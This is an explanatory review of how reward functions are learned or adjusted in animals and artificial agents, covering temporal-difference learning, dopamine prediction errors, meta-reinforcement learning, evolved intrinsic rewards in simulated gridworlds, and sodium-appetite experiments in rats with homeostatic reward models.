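# How brains and machines construct reward functions: reward learning and meta-reinforcement learning

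## Rewards, values and learning to learn

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards and punishments. The term covers both a branch of computer science, whose programs learn to play games and steer robots, and research in psychology and neuroscience on how animals and people learn from the results of their actions. Both rely on a reward function, a rule that turns an outcome or state into a number, which the learner tries to accumulate. Usually a programmer writes the rule in advance, or an experimenter assumes, for example, that a drop of juice is worth something to a monkey. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, describe rewards in most earlier work as "given and immutable".

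This picture doesn't fit animals and people well. Food loses its appeal after a large meal, and someone who has just learned the rules of a card game will work hard for a card that meant nothing to them a minute earlier. Some artificial agents now learn their own reward functions too. To see what changes in these cases, we first need to distinguish rewards from the predictions a learner builds on them.

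### States, rewards and values

At each step, an agent (an animal, a person or a program) is in some state, such as a position in a maze or a picture on a screen, and takes an action. The action leads to a new state, and the reward function assigns a number to what happened. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, often a probability for each action in each state.

A good policy collects as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. A reward of 1 counts as γ if it comes one step later and as γ² if it comes two steps later. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) gives three interpretations of γ. The agent may care more about the near future, the task may have a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step before the reward arrives, or discounting may only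 be a way to make learning less noisy.

The value function is the learner's estimate of how much discounted reward will follow from a state:

V(s) = expected sum of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, starting from state s

Reward and value can differ greatly. If winning is the only reward in chess, nearly every position has a reward of zero, yet some positions have a much higher value than others.

A learner could wait until all the rewards are in before it corrected its estimates, but it would then have to remember every step that led to them. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, makes a correction at every step instead. It compares the old prediction with the reward that has just arrived plus the prediction for the next state. The gap is the reward prediction error, δ:

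δ = r + γV(next state) − V(present state)

The learner then adds a fraction α of this error, the learning rate, to its old estimate.

### An example with two states

Suppose that state A always leads to state B, that B pays 1, and that the episode then ends. With γ at 0.9, B is worth 1 and A is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. (Some textbooks credit the reward to the step into B, which would make A worth 1. The difference is bookkeeping.)

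A temporal-difference learner that starts with both estimates at zero and has a learning rate of 0.5 reaches the correct values gradually. On the first pass only B's estimate changes, rising to 0.5, because B's estimate was still zero when A's was updated. On the second pass A's estimate rises to 0.225 and B's to 0.75. The reward's effect spreads backwards one state at a time, and A's estimate eventually settles at 0.9.

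Suppose B's reward then changes to −1, and the learner is placed directly in B several times without passing through A. Its estimate for B drops to 0, then to −0.5, and on towards −1. Its estimate for A stays at 0.9, because this is a cached value, a stored total with no record of where it came from, and only a new trip from A to B can correct it. The first such trip produces an error of −0.9 − 0.9 = −1.8 and lowers the estimate for A to 0. The next lowers it to −0.45, and further trips bring it close to its correct value of −0.9. The learner therefore prefers A to a neutral alternative worth 0 until it has made the first trip.

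A learner that has stored two separate facts, that A leads to B and that B pays −1, can multiply 0.9 by −1 and avoid A at once. Researchers call this model-based learning because the learner uses a model of its surroundings, and they call learning from cached values model-free. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, stress that the two differ in kind and not just in speed, because however well a model-free learner knows B, it cannot use that knowledge to update A without going from A to B. A model-based learner still has to find out that B has changed.

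Revaluation is a change in the worth of an outcome that alters behaviour before the learner meets the outcome again. Psychologists have long used tests of it to look for internal models. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a version for people. Participants saw two sequences of three stimuli, each ending in a different reward. They next saw only the later part of each sequence, with the rewards swapped, and then chose between the two opening stimuli. Someone who picks the correct opening stimulus has connected the new reward to a stimulus that did not appear in the second phase.

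A learner can pass such a test without planning with a full model. Russek and colleagues examine an intermediate scheme, the successor representation, which stores how often each state will follow from each other state and multiplies those frequencies by the current rewards. In the example, it would store "B follows A, weight 0.9" and correctly update A's value as soon as B's reward changed. It would fail if A began to lead somewhere else. A's value should then change even though every reward has stayed the same, so a change in an animal's preferences is weak evidence by itself that its reward function has changed.

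### Dopamine and the circuits around it

The prediction error appears to have a counterpart in the brain. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared the equation with recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. These cells lie in the midbrain and send dopamine, a chemical messenger, to wide areas of the brain. A monkey learned to touch a lever when a light came on, and received fruit juice for doing so. Early in training, most of the cells fired a burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer reacted to the juice. If the juice failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due.

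The equation yields the same sequence. Unexpected juice gives a positive error. Once the light predicts the juice, the unexpected light gives the positive error and the juice gives an error of about zero. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is negative. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the recorded cells responded this way, and the idea that they send δ to the rest of the brain became known as the dopamine prediction-error hypothesis.

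Other laboratories have found the same pattern in several species, and there is also causal evidence. A rat that already knows that a light predicts food will normally learn nothing about a sound that accompanies the light, because the food is no surprise. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, report that when Steinberg and colleagues artificially stimulated dopamine neurons in rats in this situation, the rats did learn about the added cue. The same review lists findings that fit the temporal-difference account poorly. Dopamine neurons that project to different regions behave differently, and dopamine also supports some learning that involves no reward. After an experimenter devalues a reward, the dopamine response to it shrinks immediately, which should not happen if the response depends on a cached value. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers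 either to improve the temporal-difference account substantially or to abandon it.

Even where the hypothesis holds, it leaves r unexplained. A circuit needs some measure of reward to compute δ, and Schultz and colleagues assume one, though they note that a stimulus has no fixed reward value because its worth depends on the animal's internal state and experience. Psychologists traditionally sort rewards into two classes. Primary rewards, such as food and water, are innately rewarding, while secondary rewards, such as money, gain their value by being paired with primary ones. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2026) argues for adding goal-dependent rewards, which are outcomes that count as rewarding because they match what a person is currently trying to achieve, with no earlier pairing. The distinction between reward and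 value is already unclear for secondary rewards. In the monkey experiment, the light sets off a burst of dopamine because it raises the prediction of juice, even though r is zero when the light appears.

On the standard account, the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex, holds learned values. Dopamine adjusts the connections that reach it from the cortex, and the resulting values guide the choice of action. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, seems to supply knowledge of what leads to what. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex* (Miranda, Butler and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from two macaques in a task that rewarded such knowledge. Neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a prefrontal area, tracked model-based values, but so did neurons in the caudate, part of the striatum, so the roles of the two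 regions overlap. The caudate and its neighbour the putamen also responded positively to the present reward and negatively to the previous one, much as a prediction error would. *Distinct contributions of anterior and posterior orbitofrontal cortex to outcome-guided behavior* (Liu, Porter and colleagues, 2025) reports that another prefrontal area, the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, is critical for adjusting choices when the value of outcomes changes.

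Information about bodily needs, such as hunger and thirst, comes from the hypothalamus. In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) switched on hunger-promoting neurons there in mice. The dopamine response to food rose sharply, while the response to cocaine fell. Silencing the same neurons in hungry mice weakened the response to food. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) found that stimulating these neurons also amplified dopamine responses to cues for food, but not for water. Responses to cues depend on learned predictions, so hunger must affect these predictions as well as the animal's reaction to eating.

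### Inner and outer loops

Hunger can change a reward within one animal's day. Other changes build up over many rounds of learning, and the terms for them come from meta-reinforcement learning, in which a system trains on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as two nested loops. The inner loop learns a single task, and the outer loop runs across tasks and adjusts how the inner loop learns. Their example is a robot cook that must find its way around each new owner's kitchen. Practice in one kitchen would teach it where the pots are in that kitchen, whereas an outer loop over many kitchens can teach it how to search. An agent's time learning one task is called a lifetime, which may contain many separate attempts, or episodes. The outer loop adjusts the learner to increase the reward it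 collects per lifetime, averaged over tasks. This takes far more data than ordinary learning, and the resulting learner may do poorly on tasks unlike those in training.

An outer loop can improve the learning procedure without changing the reward. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of a popular method in which the inner loop is a standard learning algorithm and the outer loop makes that algorithm more effective. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead uses a recurrent network as the entire inner loop. The network's activity feeds back into itself, which allows it to carry a memory. The outer loop sets the network's connection weights. Once those weights are frozen, the network can still learn a new task through changes in its activity alone. One theory holds that the prefrontal cortex works in a similar way.

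The other possibility is an outer loop that learns the reward function. In the system that Zheng and colleagues built, every lifetime starts with a new agent whose policy is random. The agent learns from an intrinsic reward, which a separate network generates, while the task has an extrinsic reward that its designer cares about. The outer loop adjusts the parameters η of the intrinsic reward so as to maximise

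J(η) = average over lifetimes of Σ γᵗ × (extrinsic reward at step t)

Only the reward function passes from one lifetime to the next. Zheng and colleagues contrast knowing what to strive for with knowing how to behave. Knowledge stored in a reward affects behaviour slowly, because the agent must first learn from it, but it transfers better to different agents and to environments that work differently. Natural selection is the obvious biological candidate for this kind of outer loop, with the number of offspring as the objective instead of points.

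In the two-state example, an outer loop that tunes the learning procedure might raise α from 0.5 to 1, so that A's value reaches 0.9 on the second pass. An outer loop that tunes the reward would leave α unchanged and add a small reward at A, which would draw the agent there before it had connected A with B.

### Four ways a reward can change

**Reweighting known rewards.** Standard temporal-difference learning assumes that an outcome always gives the same reward. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single reward with a weighted sum, r = m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + …, in which each r stands for one kind of reward, such as food or water, and each m for the current need for it. If the learner keeps a separate value for each kind, the total value is the sum of those values with the same weights. Suppose B holds food, and the weight on food falls from 1 to 0 after a meal. A's value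 then drops from 0.9 to 0 at once, and the learner doesn't have to make another trip or plan. The method can only reweight kinds of reward that the learner already has.

A reward of 1 point may feel like a success when the alternative gives nothing and like a failure when the alternative gives 10. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* models the reward that people learn from as a blend of the points they receive and a signal they generate internally. The blend depends partly on attention. Context had less influence when Hayes and Wedell asked participants how much reward they expected from each option instead of how they felt about it.

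**Building a new reward from a learned standard.** A young songbird memorises an adult's song and later measures its own singing against that memory. The reward for each sound it makes depends on how well the sound matches. Memorising the song takes time, but the bird can then score each new attempt as it sings.

**Choosing a new goal.** Molinaro and Collins showed people two abstract images, one labeled "Goal" and the other "Nongoal", and the participants learned which keys produced the goal image. The images had no history of reward, and the goal could change from one trial to the next. A hungry person looking for lunch is doing something close to reweighting, but changing the weights on food or water could not give value to a meaningless image.

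For each case, we can ask what changes, how fast it changes, and by what standard the new reward is good. A reward function cannot be judged by the rewards it gives, since an agent that gave itself a reward of 1 in every state would always appear to be doing well. Ranking candidate reward functions requires a separate standard, the meta reward function. In Zheng and colleagues' system it is the extrinsic reward over a lifetime, and in natural selection it is reproductive success. It is much less clear what the standard would be for a person who has just picked a goal.

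## Reward functions selected by simulated evolution

Animals find food, sex and play rewarding, not just the birth of young, even though natural selection favors reproductive success. Simulations can help explain why, since a researcher can give thousands of simulated animals different reward functions and see which ones do best.

David Ackley and Michael Littman built an early simulation of this kind in 1991. According to *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020), each agent had two neural networks, one that chose actions and one that evaluated situations. Evolution set the starting weights of both. The evaluation network stayed fixed for life, and its output trained the action network. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) classify the evolved reward as secondary. They wanted to explain primary rewards, and they framed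 the question of where those come from as a general mathematical problem.

### The optimal reward problem

A fitness function F gives a score to an agent's whole life, such as the number of meals it ate. The researcher chooses a learner, a set R of candidate reward functions and a range of environments. The optimal reward function r* is the candidate that leads to the highest expected fitness:

r* = arg max E[F(h)], over all r in R

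Here h is the complete history of one life, in which an untrained learner enters a randomly drawn environment and learns from r. E is the average over environments and over chance events within each life, and "arg max" gives the r with the largest average. In practice, the researcher simulates many lives under each candidate reward function, averages their scores and keeps the candidate with the highest average.

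F is the meta reward function here. The agent never observes F, because its learning algorithm responds only to r. The discount factor also applies only to the agent. In the gridworld experiments, the agent discounts later rewards with γ = 0.99, while F counts every meal equally. The lifetime score in Zheng and colleagues' system is one possible choice of F.

One reward function in R, the fitness-based reward, copies F as directly as possible. If F counts meals, it rewards the agent for each meal and does not distinguish between other moments. Since R includes this function, r*, the best reward function in R, must have at least as high an expected fitness. Experiments were needed to show whether another reward function does better, by how much and why.

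### Thirst, boxes and play

The first experiments took place on a 6 × 6 grid with internal walls. The agents used Q-learning, a model-free method that stores a value for every action in every state. Singh and colleagues tried each reward function with several learning rates and amounts of random exploration and kept its best result, so a poor score could not be due to a badly tuned learner.

In the hungry-thirsty world, food lies in one corner and water in another, and the corners differ between environments. A life lasts 75,000 steps. Eating relieves hunger for one step and adds one point of fitness. Drinking adds none, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst. The best one was:

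| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, reward is 0.04 lower per step when the agent is thirsty, although F ignores thirst. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, and fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Some other reward functions kept agents free of thirst for much more of their lives, but those agents ate too little.

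A penalty for thirst helps because value spreads backwards from a reward to the steps that led to it. If the agent is rewarded only for eating, drinking gains value only after the agent has found the whole route from water to food by chance. With the penalty, drinking raises the agent's reward immediately.

Another reason the hungry states have negative rewards is that these keep the learner exploring. Its value estimates start close to zero, so an action it has tried soon looks worse than one it hasn't. The simplest fitness-based reward, which gives zero for every step without a meal, lacks this effect and did very poorly.

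A second world has boxes in two of its four corners in place of food and water. Singh, Lewis and colleagues analysed it in more detail in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010). When the agent opens a box, it has one step to eat before the food escapes, and an open box closes again with a probability of 0.1 per step. In one version, closed boxes always hold food and a life lasts 10,000 steps. In the other, a life lasts 20,000 steps but the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000, so the agent cannot raise its fitness during that time.

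Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions. In the version where the boxes held no food for the first half of an agent's life, the best reward function gave a hungry agent −0.01 when it had just opened a box and −0.05 otherwise, which made opening boxes worthwhile even when they were empty. The agents spent the first half running from box to box. When food appeared, they immediately began eating at close to their full rate, while agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to food. The agents with the fitness-based reward also tended to wait beside one box until it closed, although walking to the other was usually quicker. Some reward functions led agents to open boxes even more often, but this left them less time to eat.

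The reward functions in this search could not depend on the agent's location. The best one reflected the fact that boxes are worth opening in every environment. Location was excluded, so each agent's value function had to capture where the boxes were in its particular environment.

Singh and colleagues treat opening empty boxes as a simple form of play. Harry Harlow argued in 1950 that rhesus monkeys must have a drive to manipulate objects, because they would work for hours on mechanical puzzles with no other reward. Curiosity does not seem to be a secondary reward learned through pairing with food, because children explore very soon after birth, before much pairing could take place, and exploration keeps its appeal without further pairing, whereas a secondary reward fades. On this view, exploration is itself a primary reward and differs from food only in how directly it contributes to reproduction.

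### Why fitness can be a poor reward

In another of their experiments, a simulated bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird cannot see a worm until reaching it, and does not remember where it has just looked. It learns a model of the world and plans with it at every step, but the model is based on the assumption that the bird's present observation contains everything relevant.

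The candidate rewards had two parts:

r = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The second part is 0 if the bird took that action one step ago and approaches 1 as c grows.

Over 10,000 steps, a bird with the fitness-based reward (β₁ = 1, β₂ = 0) ate an average of 1.09 worms. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5, and a bird with the best reward (β₁ = 0.147, β₂ = 0.989) ate 408.7. The fitness-based bird did worse than chance because its model predicted food in places where it had eaten before, and it got stuck. The bird with the best reward had the same faulty model, but the bonus for neglected actions kept it moving.

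The useful reward in each of these worlds makes up for something the agent lacks. In the boxes world, life is usually too short for the learner to find the best policy from meals alone. In the worm world, the bird lacks memory and an adequate model, and a longer life would not help it. As Singh and colleagues note, the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels reached a similar conclusion about human preferences in 2006. If a person fully understood how the world worked, the best preference would be to want as many descendants as possible. Valuing eating and sex for their own sake is useful only because people lack that understanding.

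Programmers often speed up learning with shaping rewards, which are extra rewards designed to leave the best policy unchanged. These would be less useful here. Adding them is equivalent to starting the learner with different value estimates, so their influence disappears as it learns. In the boxes world, the habit of opening boxes might die out before the food arrived. In the worm world, the bird gets stuck if it follows the policy that looks best under the fitness-based reward and its faulty model, so the reward has to change that policy.

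### What happens when the limits are removed

If a special reward is useful only because the learner is limited, its advantage should disappear when those limits are removed. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this by letting the bird see the worm and varying how many steps ahead it could plan, from 0 to 9. Reaching a worm never requires more than eight steps of planning. They searched for the best reward at each planning depth and compared it with the fitness-based reward.

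At planning depths of eight or more, the fitness-based reward produced optimal behaviour. At depth zero, the bird moved at random whatever its reward. In between, the special reward helped a great deal, and at some depths it helped at least as much as planning two more steps ahead.

Removing one limit is not enough if another remains. The bird that could not see the worm was already able to plan as far ahead as it liked, yet it did terribly with the fitness-based reward. Sorg and colleagues repeated that test and added two worlds in which the agent's model was wrong in other ways. The results, in worms per 1,000 steps, were:

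| World | What the agent lacks | Fitness-based reward | Best reward found | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | Sight of the worm and memory of where it has looked | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Dark room | The ability to tell two neighbouring squares apart | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Windy room | A model that links the wind to the worm's position | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

For the hidden worm, the benchmark is an agent that remembers where it has looked. It ate about 55 per cent more than the bird with the best reward, so the reward only partly made up for the bird's lack of memory. For the other two worlds, the benchmark is the best agent that avoids the troublesome squares. The best reward in those worlds penalised the agent for entering places where its model made large errors, and with it the agent did almost as well as the benchmark.

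Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from a special reward, because it could already find the behaviour that maximises fitness. Their planning experiment supports this for one kind of limit in one small world, but they do not prove it in general.

### Evolving programs that compute rewards

Checking every candidate is practical only when R is small. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) instead used genetic programming in the hungry-thirsty world. This method keeps a population of small computer programs and forms new ones by altering and recombining the most successful. Each program read some of the state variables and returned a reward.

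Programs that read only hunger and thirst beat the best of the original 3,240 reward functions, because they could return values between the preset ones. The result improved slightly when Niekum also supplied the agent's position. Niekum then added two or four irrelevant random variables, and the search slowed only a little, which suggests that it learned to ignore them. In the fuller account, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) write that such a search helps when environments vary, when they change over time and when lives are short.

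### Birth and death in place of a score

In all these experiments, the researcher writes down F and selects the winners, but natural evolution has no such formula. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) leaves selection to births and deaths in a shared world. Agents gain energy from food and lose it by moving and by staying alive. Those with more energy are more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. The risk of death also rises with age.

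Each newborn starts with a random policy and learns throughout its life. It inherits two reward weights from its parent, with small random changes. One weight multiplies the food it eats, and the other multiplies the force of its movements. Both weights were near zero at the start of the simulation. Kanagawa and Doya expected food to become rewarding and movement, which uses energy, to become slightly unpleasant.

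After 300 to 400 generations, the food weight was positive for almost all agents in all five runs. The movement weight was slightly negative in three runs and strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a reward for moving helps young agents explore before they have found any food, though it may waste energy later in life. When the food supply occasionally moved, the movement weight became mostly negative in all five runs. In a smaller world with plentiful food, the weights hardly evolved, because agents survived regardless of what they found rewarding.

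The strangest result was that the reward weight for poisonous food ended up positive in most runs, even though eating it cost energy. The agents still survived, with a larger reward for normal food. Weak selection may explain this. When Kanagawa and Doya let the weights mutate without selection, the weights drifted towards large positive and negative values after many mutations. An evolved reward is therefore good evidence that the thing it rewards is useful only if selection on it was strong.

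When many agents evolve together, there may be no single best reward for evolution to find. Abrantes and colleagues point out that each agent's environment includes the other agents, so r* changes as those agents learn and evolve. The researchers propose a fixed reward for the survival and spread of an agent's genes, including copies carried by relatives. In two simple worlds, this reward produced agents that survived and reproduced better than those from a leading evolutionary algorithm. A reward close to fitness can therefore work well, but this one relies on information that only a simulator can provide.

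### Mothers that adjust their offspring's rewards

Mutation changes reward functions at random, but in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) used the agents' experience to guide the changes. The agents live for up to 200 simulated seconds, and their reward function is a weighted sum of seven components, including food, reproduction, pain and the coins they pick up. They learn continuously and share a single policy.

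Each agent inherits its weights from its mother, together with an expectation of how much reward of each kind it should have collected by a given age. When it becomes a mother, it compares its own totals with those expectations. If it has collected more coin reward than expected, it passes on a slightly higher coin weight and a higher expectation, and if it has collected less, it passes on lower ones. Only the pain weight is fixed. Rewards therefore keep changing across the population, but only at births. Because offspring inherit the effects of their mother's experience, this resembles cultural transmission more than genetic inheritance.

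The rule by itself does not favour useful behaviour, since a mother that spends its life chasing useless coins will pass on a higher coin weight. But such agents have fewer offspring on average, so lower coin weights spread.

Bailey tested this by training agents to collect useless coins and then steadily increasing the supply. With fixed rewards, all 80 populations died out because the agents spent too much time on coins. This happened even when they could keep learning and their bodies could evolve. With reward updating and no bodily evolution, 80 per cent of populations survived a slow increase in coins and 83 per cent survived a fast one. The reward weight for coins fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 or 0.04. When bodies could also evolve, all 12 populations died out under the fast increase.

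When Bailey made coins supply energy and increase the chance of reproduction, their reward weight rose to its maximum of 1. This took about 4,000 seconds (20 maximum lifespans) when the benefit was strong and about 8,000 seconds (40 maximum lifespans) when it was weak. When coins were mildly poisonous and their supply grew slowly, the weight fell almost to zero and 75 per cent of populations survived. When the poison was stronger and the supply grew faster, no populations survived, because the agents died out before their rewards could adapt.

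### How much the designers supplied

These worlds are tiny, and much of what happened in them depended on their designers' choices. Singh and colleagues set the rate at which boxes close so that agents would benefit from walking between them. Kanagawa and Doya chose rates of energy use that kept their population alive, and when they doubled the energy used for movement, every population died out. The range of possible reward functions was also narrow. Singh and colleagues included the bird's bonus for neglected actions because they expected it to help, so the search only had to find its weight.

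Experiments in small simulated worlds show that an agent can score higher on a researcher's objective when it learns from a different reward than when it learns from the objective itself, and they show why. They give little evidence of how large this advantage would be for a real animal, and they don't establish which rewards evolution built into human brains. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has a detailed account of those rewards.

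Some evidence suggests that the results extend beyond worlds built to produce them. Sorg and colleagues also used Acrobot, a standard test in which a learner must swing up a two-part arm in as few steps as possible by turning its middle joint. A reward for the height of the arm's tip, with a small penalty per step, improved learning at all but the coarsest level of detail in the learner's value estimates. The weights that worked best in the dark room also worked well in the windy room, and vice versa. For larger problems, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) replaced exhaustive search with a method that gradually improves the reward as the agent learns.

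Someone still has to choose what a reward can depend on. Niekum's programs could combine variables freely, but Niekum supplied the variables. Bailey calls the components of the agents' reward function "somewhat arbitrary". In one test, agents that had never seen a coin began with a coin weight of 0.001, which stayed near zero when coins were useless and rose to 1 when they were beneficial. The agents could adapt to coins only because Bailey had already included a term for them. Bailey suggests that agents could add their own terms when they meet something surprising enough, but leaves open how to build such a mechanism.

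## Salt appetite in rats: rewards that depend on bodily need

Evolution changes reward functions over generations, but an animal's needs can change within hours. Salt is a good way to test how quickly rewards can adjust. Wild animals often run short of sodium, but laboratory rats normally get plenty in their food. An experimenter can therefore make a rat need sodium for the first time in its life and observe how it responds.

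### The salt-lever experiment

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats in a chamber with levers that slid out of the walls. One lever appeared with a sound, followed by a squirt of sugar water into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall appeared with a different sound, followed by a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. Rats won't usually drink anything that salty, so the squirts came through an implanted tube. No squirt followed the third lever.

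Psychologists call this arrangement Pavlovian conditioning. The animal learns that a cue predicts an outcome, but its actions don't affect whether the outcome arrives. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that together mimic severe sodium loss. The next day they presented the levers without sugar or salt. As soon as the salt lever first appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it, grasped it and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although they had always found the strong salt water disgusting. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third lever, so the injections had not simply made them more active or more attracted to levers in general.

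Later that day, salt water followed the lever again. The rats now made the tongue and paw movements that rats make when something tastes good, about 40 times as often as on any previous day. These pairings did not make the salt lever any more attractive. Five days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the rats partly returned to avoiding the lever, though they had not tasted the strong salt solution in the meantime.

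Earlier experiments had shown that sodium-depleted rats seek out flavours and places they associate with salt, but those rats might only have been looking for a way to end their discomfort. Robinson and Berridge showed that the cue itself, a metal lever, becomes attractive, since the rats chewed it even though chewing brought them no salt. They also showed that a new need can overturn even a strong learned aversion. The study was small, but nearly every rat behaved this way.

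### Why a cached value is not enough

If A in the earlier two-state example is the lever and B is the salt water, with a reward of −1, a temporal-difference learner with γ = 0.9 learns a value of −0.9 for the lever. Sodium depletion might change the reward for salt water to +1, but the lever's cached value is still −0.9, so the learner should retreat when the lever next appears.

The rats could not have learned to approach the lever during the test, because no salt followed it. The first presentation gives a prediction error of 0 − (−0.9) = 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.5, the lever's value rises from −0.9 to −0.45, then to about −0.23, and on towards zero. A rat that learned this way would gradually stop avoiding the lever, but it would have no reason to approach it until it had tasted salt in its new condition.

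One possible fix is to include the animal's sodium level in the state, so that "lever while depleted" and "lever while not depleted" have separate values. Millidge and colleagues point out that such a learner would still have to experience salt while depleted to learn that salt is good in that state. It would also need to learn separate values for every level of hunger, thirst and sodium.

### Dopamine responses to salt

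In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) recorded how dopamine neurons respond to the taste of salt. They used a protein that glows when neurons are active, and measured the light from the midbrains of six rats. A five-second tone came before each drink. The drink was sugar solution on three-quarters of trials and salt solution on the rest.

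When the rats had normal sodium levels, dopamine activity rose when they drank sugar and fell below baseline when they received salt. After sodium depletion, salt produced a large rise, bigger than sugar did, and the response to sugar shrank somewhat. The same tone came before both drinks, so the rats could not tell which was coming, and the difference between the responses must have depended on taste. In the equation for δ, the reward r for salt had changed from negative to positive.

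Dopamine neurons reflect this reversal but don't seem to cause it. Verharen and colleagues blocked dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that receives much of this dopamine, and the rats' appetite for salt did not change. The researchers conclude that the reversal must arise elsewhere in the brain.

These rats were tasting salt when their dopamine responses changed, but *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes responses to a cue alone. The recordings came from the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the nucleus accumbens. In rats with normal sodium levels, neurons there fired strongly to a tone that predicted sugar but not to one that predicted strong salt. When the rats were depleted of sodium for the first time, the neurons fired at least as much to the salt tone as to the sugar tone, before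 the rats had tasted salt again. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) notes that approach movements cannot explain the firing, because a rat cannot walk up to a tone as it can to a lever.

### Reward as a reduction in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a formula for how much an outcome is worth to a body in a given condition. Each regulated quantity, such as sodium, water or temperature, has a present level h and a setpoint h*. Drive is the overall distance between the two:

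D = (Σ |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m), summed over all the regulated quantities

The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

The exponents n and m determine how steeply drive grows and how different needs interact. In the simplest useful case there is one quantity, n is 2 and m is 1, so drive is the squared deviation from the setpoint. The table shows the reward for an outcome that raises the level by 15 units:

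| Level before | Level after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 below setpoint | 15 below | 900 | 225 | 675 |
| 20 below setpoint | 5 below | 400 | 25 | 375 |
| 5 below setpoint | 10 above | 25 | 100 | −75 |
| At setpoint | 15 above | 0 | 225 | −225 |

The same outcome is worth more to an animal in greater need, and it becomes a punishment if it overshoots the setpoint by enough. A rat with normal sodium levels that receives a mouthful of very salty water corresponds to the bottom row of the table. If the rat is depleted of sodium, it moves up the table, but the formula stays the same.

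When m is 1, the needs add separately, so thirst doesn't affect the value of food. Keramati and Gutkin prefer exponents with n > m > 1, which make one large need reduce the reward for meeting another. For example, if n is 4 and m is 2, removing a hunger deviation of 2 earns a reward of 4 when the animal isn't thirsty, but only about 0.85 when its thirst deviation is 3. This fits evidence that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour, although courtship can also override thirst, as it does in male zebra finches.

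Food and water take time to reach the blood, but dopamine neurons respond to them at once. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate what food or drink will do for the body, and computes reward from this estimate. In a 1969 experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that delivered it directly to their stomachs. Saccharin can likewise be rewarding because its taste leads the brain to expect energy that saccharin doesn't contain.

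### Why chasing these rewards protects the body

Keramati and Gutkin prove that a learner that maximises its discounted reward also minimises its discounted drive. Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive one step later, and so on until the body reaches its setpoint. The total discounted reward is:

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each later drive appears twice, once as the end of one step and once as the start of the next. Collecting the terms gives:

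D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The learner cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive whenever γ is below 1, so the learner can increase the total only by making the sum in the second bracket smaller. This means staying close to the setpoint, especially in the near future.

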